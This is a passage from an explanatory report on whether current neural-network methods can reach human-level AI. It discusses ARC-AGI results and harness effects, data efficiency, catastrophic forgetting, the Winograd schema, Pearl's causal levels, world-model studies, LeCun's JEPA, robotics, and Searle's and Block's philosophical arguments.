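| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 3.0% (o3, 2025) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
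| Later AI score | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two testers whose ARC-AGI-1 results appear in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) did better on the puzzles than most people do. Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary adults averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles.

The first models to try ARC-AGI-3 often failed in ways that suggested they could not learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases where a model noticed what an action did in one place but never worked out the general rule, or mistook the game for one it knew from training. In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding why and could not apply what had worked to the next level. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored under half a percent. Four months after the test appeared, Claude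 Opus 5 scored 30 percent.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which of two harnesses ARC Prize used to test it. A harness is the program that passes information between a model and its task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. Even on its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter.

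Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 had used the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with the 62.7 percent Astra got with that harness. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model could keep its reasoning.

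The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general settings fair if they are open to every customer, but not software made for the test. He has good reason to exclude such software. With a harness that researchers had developed on three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for the games. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

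With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after an AI could complete the games. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score doesn't penalise computation between moves, so the comparison ignores thinking time.

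That computation is expensive. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who completed it, which would not meet the requirement that human-level AI cost no more than human workers. Such prices can fall quickly, and they also depend on the method. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than a thousandfold difference in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests.

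### What ARC now shows

High scores on the first two versions may partly reflect practice. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation believes the leading models were trained on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. If so, *P* in Chollet's formula was larger than it appeared, and the models learned less efficiently than their scores suggest.

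This explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because its designers made the private games unlike the public ones. Astra may still have trained on many other games, and outsiders can't check how many. But the human testers were adults who had presumably played games too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Success on three fairly different versions reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because even the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

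ARC Prize gives much the same reason for not calling Astra AGI. It accepts that Astra can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and pursue goals in it without instructions, and describes this as "meaningful progress towards generalization". But it says the games aren't as open-ended as the real world, and wants future tests to cover open-ended innovation. Chollet reviewed the text before publication.

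In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on text, had "plateaued on true generalization". He can still defend that claim, because according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they could not reason before answering. But the claim applies only to the narrowest kind of extension, which is more pretraining. Reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and a way to keep that reasoning took models from near zero to human level on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Critics had long treated ARC as good evidence that neural networks can't learn new rules from a few examples. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* still cited their "persistent difficulty" with it in March 2026. Neural networks can now learn new rules from a few examples,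 at least in small, closed worlds.

### How much data a child gets

A model can learn a game in a few dozen moves only after an enormous amount of training. Yann LeCun's comparison of a language model with a four-year-old, described earlier, is about this training. His figures work out to 115 terabytes of data for the child and 60 for the model, but the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he allowed for more text, up to 30 trillion tokens, and rounded both totals to 100.

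These totals are a poor measure of how much data children need, because of the objections raised earlier that vision is repetitive and that people born blind develop ordinary intelligence. If the totals were a good measure, they would weaken the argument from data hunger, because they would mean that children need as much data as language models do. LeCun could reply that blind children explore the world by touch, sound and movement, but he would then no longer be relying on the byte count.

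The difference in data is much clearer for language. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens processes about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained models on no more than 100 million words. The winning models in the first competition outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, mostly on tests of grammar and basic language understanding. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

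Such results show that learning some parts of language takes far less data than companies use. Nobody has yet trained a model to reason like a 13-year-old on only as much language as a 13-year-old has heard. But developers have had little reason to try while text was cheap, and training can be made to use data more efficiently. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford matched a standard training method with about a fifth of the data by using much more computing power. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which carefully chosen text worked better than much larger but messier collections.

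The amount of data a model needs also matters less to an engineer than to a psychologist. Every person has to learn to read separately, while a company can train a model once and copy it millions of times. A machine that needed as many words as 150,000 children encounter growing up could still meet the standard for human-level AI if that much text existed. The objection is strongest for skills that leave few records, such as how a particular workshop repairs its machines.

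### Evolution and innate knowledge

A common reply to the comparison with children is that evolution has already trained them. On this view, a fair count of the data humans learn from would include the experience of millions of generations, and a language model's training would be comparable to evolution and childhood together.

The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. At 2 bits for each of its roughly 3 billion letters, the genome holds about 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, more than 2,500 times as much. Chollet calls evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel, which can pass on only facts that stay the same over very long periods, and notes that people share most of their core knowledge with other primates. Evolution can't have stored anything like the contents of the internet,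 but it could have found a very good learning procedure, because a short program can describe one. If it did, that would explain why present models need so much data, but it would also suggest that they lack a better way to learn.

Gary Marcus concludes that engineers should build more innate structure into AI systems. In a 2018 paper on innateness, he listed what he thought a general learner needs from the start, including representations of objects, places, paths and causes, and a way to distinguish an individual from its kind. He pointed out that DeepMind gave even AlphaZero, its successor to AlphaGo, the rules of the game, a search method and a network design suited to boards, although it presented the system as learning without human knowledge. Animals also provide evidence for innate structure, since a foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves hardly any time for trial and error.

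Marcus is probably right that every good learner starts with some built-in structure. The dispute is about how much, and whether people have to write it. Chollet agreed with him in 2019 that general AI systems should have core knowledge built in by hand. The models that later did well on ARC are weak evidence for this recommendation. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, they contain no hand-written module for objects or geometry, and they seem to have learned enough about both from their training. Vong's network likewise connected words with objects without any built-in concept of an object. These results are strong evidence that machines can learn such knowledge. No one knows whether a machine could learn it as quickly as an infant does without more innate structure.

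### Catastrophic forgetting

People keep learning throughout their lives without losing what they already know. Neural networks have great difficulty with this, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then trained it to add 2. After a few rounds of training on the new sums, it got nearly all the old ones wrong.

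A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output for (1, 1), which should be 1 | Output for (1, 0), which should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on (1, 0) alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights in the last row fit both facts, so the network has enough capacity for them. It forgets the older fact because the error during training on (1, 0) doesn't reflect the damage to that fact. The second input is 0 during this training, so *w*₂ doesn't change.

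The simplest remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that language models trained this way on large amounts of new text performed about as well as models retrained from scratch on everything, while using much less compute. When the new text resembled the old, a mix with 5 percent old text was enough. Another remedy is to change fewer weights. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts. When they adjusted all the weights, its score on an older set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent. When they adjusted only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the facts equally well. Forgetting is a serious engineering problem, but researchers have greatly reduced it without a new principle of learning.

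Companies have other reasons to keep a released model's weights fixed. The same weights usually serve millions of people, so a model that learned one customer's secrets could reveal them to another, and malicious users could train it to misbehave. Every change would also make the safety tests done before release less reliable. Separate weights for each customer would avoid some of these problems but would cost much more. Ordinary conversations also seldom contain clear feedback on whether the model did well.

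### Prompts and notes as a substitute

A model can learn from its prompt even when its weights don't change. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that such models got nearly all of this ability from the example translations rather than the book's grammatical explanations, though this was still quick learning from a small amount of data.

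In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, models usually drew more conclusions from facts in their prompt than from facts they were trained on, which is one advantage of learning from a prompt. But a prompt has a maximum length, long prompts are expensive, and the model loses everything in the prompt when the session ends. To carry something over, the model or its harness has to save notes for the model to read in the next session.

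Dwarkesh Patel had defended language models against Sutton, but in 2025 he doubted that notes could replace learning on the job. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. He thought no set of instructions would enable a student to play well at the first attempt. The comparison is a little unfair, because the next "student" is the same model and already has a wide range of skills. Much office work also depends on things that people can write down, such as a client's preferences or the reason for an odd step in a procedure. Notes are a poorer substitute where workers improve through practice and can't say exactly how.

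On ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept detailed notes, including a compact shorthand that ARC Prize says it invented to record objects, rules and plans. It scored 62.7 percent with these notes alone and 99.9 percent with the preserved reasoning as well, so even in small games with simple rules, it did not reliably write down everything it would later need. The adapter also condensed long records automatically, which shows that a good summary can be enough for a game. Six months in a job would produce far more to summarise, and a worker often doesn't know in advance which details will matter.

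Some models keep learning in their weights after deployment. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was updating its next-edit suggestion model several times a day by rewarding suggestions that users accepted. That model does one narrow job and gets immediate feedback on each suggestion, in a service that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. An assistant in a small office would have to improve for that office alone, from a few corrections a week, many of them vague or late.

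## Common sense, cause and effect, and the physical world

New employees already know many things no manager would think to write down, for example that a large object won't fit into a small box. Critics of current methods have long argued that machines lack this kind of common sense. Many also argue that machines can't work out what causes what, or how physical objects behave.

### The Winograd schema

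In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with short puzzles about pronouns. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. A simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun doesn't help, because it gets only one of the two sentences right.

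*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history. The only contest, in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun puzzles from existing texts. The best of six programs scored 58 percent, not much better than guessing. Most entrants had Cyc's difficulty on a smaller scale. They had written down only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones.

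Language models then solved the puzzles within about two years. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original collection was 57.1 percent, in 2018. The best score rose to 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. People score about 95 percent.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test had failed, not that machines had acquired common sense. About one in seven of the sentences could be solved by word association. For instance, in a sentence about a tree that crashes through a roof, a model can guess that the roof is what needs to be repaired because people often write about repairing roofs. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly once they corrected for such clues, for lenient scoring and for what the models had picked up from training data.

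In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding language. His warning counts against the charge that the critics moved the goalposts, which might seem fair because Davis and Gary Marcus wrote many of the puzzles and also co-wrote the paper. Davis, Marcus and their co-authors also admit that they were wrong to assume that a machine must need common sense for a task because people use it.

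That admission weakens both the test and the first premise of the incapacity argument, much as the success of chess programs did. Kocijan and colleagues suggested two better tests: answering open questions about a long document, and carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, though not always well.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

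Judea Pearl has made a more mathematical objection. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), he sorts questions about causes into three levels:

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients who took the drug recovered? | *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) |
| Doing | How many would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug? | *P*(*y* ∣ do(*x*)) |
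| Imagining otherwise | This patient took the drug and died. Would he have lived without it? | *P*(*y*ₓ ∣ *x*′, *y*′) |

Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. He placed neural networks at the lowest level because they learn patterns in data they passively receive. In his view, no amount of such data would let them work out the effects of an action.

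Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| Condition on arrival | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug did worse. But among mild cases they did better, and among severe cases they also did better. The correlation reverses because doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, so severity affected both the treatment and the outcome. To estimate what the drug does, one averages over the levels of severity, *z*, in the proportions in which they occur among all patients:

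*P*(*y* ∣ do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* ∣ *x*, *z*) · *P*(*z*)

Half of the patients were mild cases, so this gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 percent with the drug and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent without it, which means the drug helps.

The same numbers could come from a different situation, in which doctors gave the drug at random and the rows show whether a patient later developed a complication ("mild" now means no and "severe" means yes). The complication occurred in 80 of the 100 patients who took the drug and 20 of those who did not, so the drug caused it in many patients. Comparing patients only within each row would hide this harm. The bottom row now gives the right answer, that the drug lowers recovery by 20 percentage points.

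The same 200 records thus support opposite advice, depending on what caused what. A network trained on them to predict recovery would predict equally well in both cases, and it could not work out whether to recommend the drug even from a million more records of the same kind.

Even an experiment can fail to answer questions at the highest level. If half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a randomised trial die, the drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The patients who died after taking the drug would have survived without it only in the second case, but the trial's results are the same in both.

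### Whether text or action gets round Pearl's argument

Pearl's reasoning is sound for a network that sees only hospital records, but language models also train on medical journals. A sentence such as "patients given the drug at random recovered more often" contains information about the effect of an intervention, even though the model only reads about it. Text also contains people's explanations of why things happen and what would have happened otherwise. Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview that his theorem had not allowed for training text that already contained causal knowledge.

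Critics can reply that a model may only be repeating causal facts it has read. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued this in 2023, calling language models "causal parrots", and some evidence from that year fits their view. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right about 97 percent of the time on a standard set of questions about which of two things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. But the set was public, and its answers are mostly common knowledge. Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote yes-or-no problems like the hospital example, some with made-up causes and effects. GPT-4 got only about 70 percent right, even with step-by-step guidance on the method, and guessing would get about 50 percent. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these scores show little about current systems.

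A model can also learn from text how to discover causes that nobody has described. In a 2023 study, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a network only to imitate records of an expert who changed one variable at a time, observed the effect and then used the result. When the network could act for itself, it ran such experiments and discovered causal links that were not in its training data.

Acting is an even more direct way around the argument, and Pearl allows for it. He says children learn the effects of actions through play, and planning programs learn them by carrying out the actions available to them. A programming agent that changes a line of code and reruns the tests is doing an experiment, and so was GPT-6 Astra when it pressed keys in ARC-AGI-3's games to see what they did. But agents can learn this way only about actions they can take. No laboratory can try out Pearl's example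 of banning cigarettes, so a machine would have to reason from other evidence, as people do.

There is good reason to think that human-level AI needs some grasp of causes. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. Their theorem supports Pearl's claim that such a machine needs a causal model, but gives no reason to think that training can't produce one. Pearl's argument is about the information a system receives, so it rules out learning about causes from passive records alone, but it doesn't rule out neural networks.

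### The board inside Othello-GPT

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence might build one, or they might learn many surface patterns that usually give the right answer.

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules and no picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. A version trained without any games that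 began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games with that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

To test whether Othello-GPT represented the board internally, Li and colleagues trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the activity of Othello-GPT's units. The probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent when they used an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

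A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. Othello-GPT's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, which is strong evidence that the network was using a representation of the board.

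Later work strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler probe was enough when they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board in seven language models trained on the game.

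### Taxi routes without a map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but more than 99 percent of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

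Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, the same onward routes should be possible from both. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. The networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced detours, the networks often failed to reach the destination.

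These networks may have represented the city more accurately than they navigated it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these networks, which had been trained on random wanderings through the city. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from that activity at least 90 percent of the time. When they edited the activity to represent a neighbouring intersection, the network chose the right move for the new place in 93 percent of 200 cases.

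Beckmann and colleagues traced many of the errors to the network losing track of its position, even though its map was good. Its codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and on long routes, when the destination is still far away, the code for the current position becomes weak enough for another to replace it. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct code, the share of detours that reached the destination rose only from 63 to 72 percent, so the network had other weaknesses too.

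The result also depended heavily on the training routes. In a network trained only on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 13 percent of intersections, and the network completed none of the detours. The original verdict therefore holds for that network. Random routes cross the city in every direction, while shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a taxi could take. As with SCAN, a network may learn a general structure only if its training examples require it.

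### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately, and Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether a network could make the same advance. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

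They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas to fit the network's answers produced a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. In one set, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

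Part of this test was unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have learned that mass from positions. But it could have learned the distance, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

Vafa and colleagues also took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves, so they had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task. This is consistent with the earlier discovery of a board inside Othello-GPT if a network can hold information for one purpose without fully using it when it learns something new.

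Two later papers suggest remedies. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn Newtonian gravity if their designers build in a few general assumptions, such as that nearby positions should have similar representations and that the next position depends mainly on the most recent ones. None of these assumptions includes a law of gravity, but people had to choose them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of the same size, they could recover 95 percent of the streets from the network trained this way, up from 82 percent for the other.

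### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun wants to base the whole system on predicting internal states. He has long argued that text alone can't produce human-level AI, partly because of the data arithmetic described earlier, and he doesn't think predicting every detail of a video would work either.

If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that predicts the brightness of each pixel and is penalized by squared error does best by predicting a half-faded ball on each side, which never happens. A language model avoids this problem because it can give a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, but there are far too many possible next video frames to list. Most of the detail in those frames, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable and irrelevant.

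In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary instead. Training works like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns what the system has seen so far, *x*, into a list of numbers, *E*(*x*).
2. An encoder also turns what actually happens next, *y*, into numbers, *E*(*y*).
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates *E*(*y*) from *E*(*x*) and, for a robot, the action *a* it is about to take.
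4. The computer adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the estimate and *E*(*y*). The encoder can therefore leave out the leaves, since nothing in the training rewards keeping details that the predictor can't predict.

The encoder could turn every input into the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Developers prevent this in various ways, such as computing *E*(*y*) with a separate copy of the encoder that changes slowly.

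To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and tries out many sequences of actions in its predictor. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, observes the result and repeats. A language model can also compare plans in writing, but this system is designed to compare them.

The published results are promising but limited. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed a JEPA network pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. They used the network's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On one test, the error was higher for the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs, while several language models that could process video and a network that predicted pixels were close to chance. But later that year, another group at Meta, where LeCun then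 worked, published a harder version of the test. People got nearly all of it right, but most models, including a newer JEPA, were again close to chance.

The newer network, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Mido Assran and colleagues then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. In two laboratories that were new to the system, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. The system took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while one that predicted images took four minutes and never completed the task. However, people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, and the results were sensitive to the camera's position.

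### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop this approach. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the Paris company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (March 2026) says the company was starting with fundamental research, so it had no plans for immediate revenue. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun gave no date for a first model. He acknowledged that language models were becoming very good at writing code, but said this would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

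In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The same month, his colleague Pascale Fung claimed in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate images. Outsiders can hardly check AMI's progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch article, names the company as an example of this secrecy.

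Others have moved in the same direction. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. IT之家 reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind wants AI systems to gain physical intuition from simulated worlds before they derive formulas or write code. Large investments show that many people find the idea plausible, but they are not evidence that it works. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

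If JEPA succeeds, its success will count against the claim that larger language models are enough, but it will not show that neural networks are the wrong approach. JEPA's encoders and predictors are neural networks, often transformers, and they learn through small weight changes, as language models do.

### Robots built on language models

LeCun's rivals have tried to use language models to control robots. To build a vision-language-action model, developers start with a language model that can also process pictures and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it outputs motor commands as well as words. They hope that what the model has learned from the internet about mugs and dishwashers will help it handle them.

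Neural networks can transfer some physical skills to new settings. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model for controlling robots. It was trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in some 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the internet. Robots running it could put dishes in a sink or make a bed in homes that were not in the training data, though they still made mistakes. Critics had said neural networks lacked this form of transfer.

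Such robots perform much worse on long and varied tasks. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an international competition, tested programs on 50 household jobs in a realistic simulation. The winning entry, which built on π0.5, scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. A real kitchen may be easier or harder than the simulation.

Video generators, which predict pixels, have not clearly learned physics either. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained such networks on simulated balls that moved slowly or fast. When they started a new video with a ball at medium speed, the networks tended to make it drift towards one of the speeds they had seen in training. They had apparently copied similar examples instead of learning that a ball with no force on it keeps its speed. Larger networks and more data did not solve this.

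These results don't show whether LeCun's approach is better. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with an older robot model and an image predictor, not with the strongest robots built on language models, and their tasks were much simpler than cleaning a kitchen. All these experiments also date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what robots can do now. A robot could also combine the two approaches, using a language model to choose a goal, such as putting a cup in the sink, and a JEPA to plan the movements.

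Physical work matters for the incapacity argument because human-level AI has to be able to do plumbing and nursing too. But the main obstacle may be a shortage of data. Language models could be trained on trillions of words that people had already written, while recordings of robot hands at work have to be made on purpose. Companies can make more of these recordings with large numbers of robots or in simulation. The critics' case on this point will weaken if robots improve steadily as this data grows. If robots still fail in unfamiliar kitchens after training in thousands of others, LeCun will have a much better argument that they need a different way of learning.

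## Whether good performance would be genuine thinking

Even if a robot could clean any kitchen as well as a person, some critics would say that it did not understand what a kitchen was. This objection differs from the claim that machines will fail at tasks, though people often confuse the two. Someone who says that a language model "doesn't really understand" arithmetic may mean that it will get sums wrong, or that it would not understand arithmetic even if it got them right.

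A forecast of human-level AI depends only on the first complaint, because the definition concerns performance and cost. For this reason, AI Impacts left two arguments by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block out of its catalogue. A lack of understanding could still matter to the forecast if it made machines fail at some task, but the critic would then have to say which task and why.

### Searle's Chinese room

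In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English instructions for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. He follows the instructions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker.

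The argument has three steps:

1. A program consists entirely of instructions for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such instructions and still not understand a word of Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The strongest objection, the "systems reply", is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the stored symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

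This answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose a woman works through a chess program by hand, without knowing that its symbols stand for chess pieces. She may beat a grandmaster without knowing that she is playing chess. Her ignorance is little evidence of how well the process plays, and the man's ignorance may be equally little evidence of whether his process understands. Searle would say that playing chess is mere behaviour and understanding is not. He also complained that his opponents' only reason to credit the system with understanding was its behaviour, when the dispute was about whether behaviour is enough. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the system lacks understanding.

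Whoever is right, the Chinese room can't support the claim that current methods will fall short of human-level AI, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers were "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. His argument also applies equally to every program, including one that simulates each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man running that program by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and denied that either the man or the pipes would understand Chinese. So the argument gives no reason to prefer a hybrid system, or one based on some new principle of learning, to a larger language model. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that running the right program is enough to make a machine think.

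### Block's lookup table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long test without any intelligence. A large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

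1. If the ability to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then whatever has this ability is intelligent.
2. The machine has this ability.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only repeats what its programmers thought of.
4. The ability is therefore not enough, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

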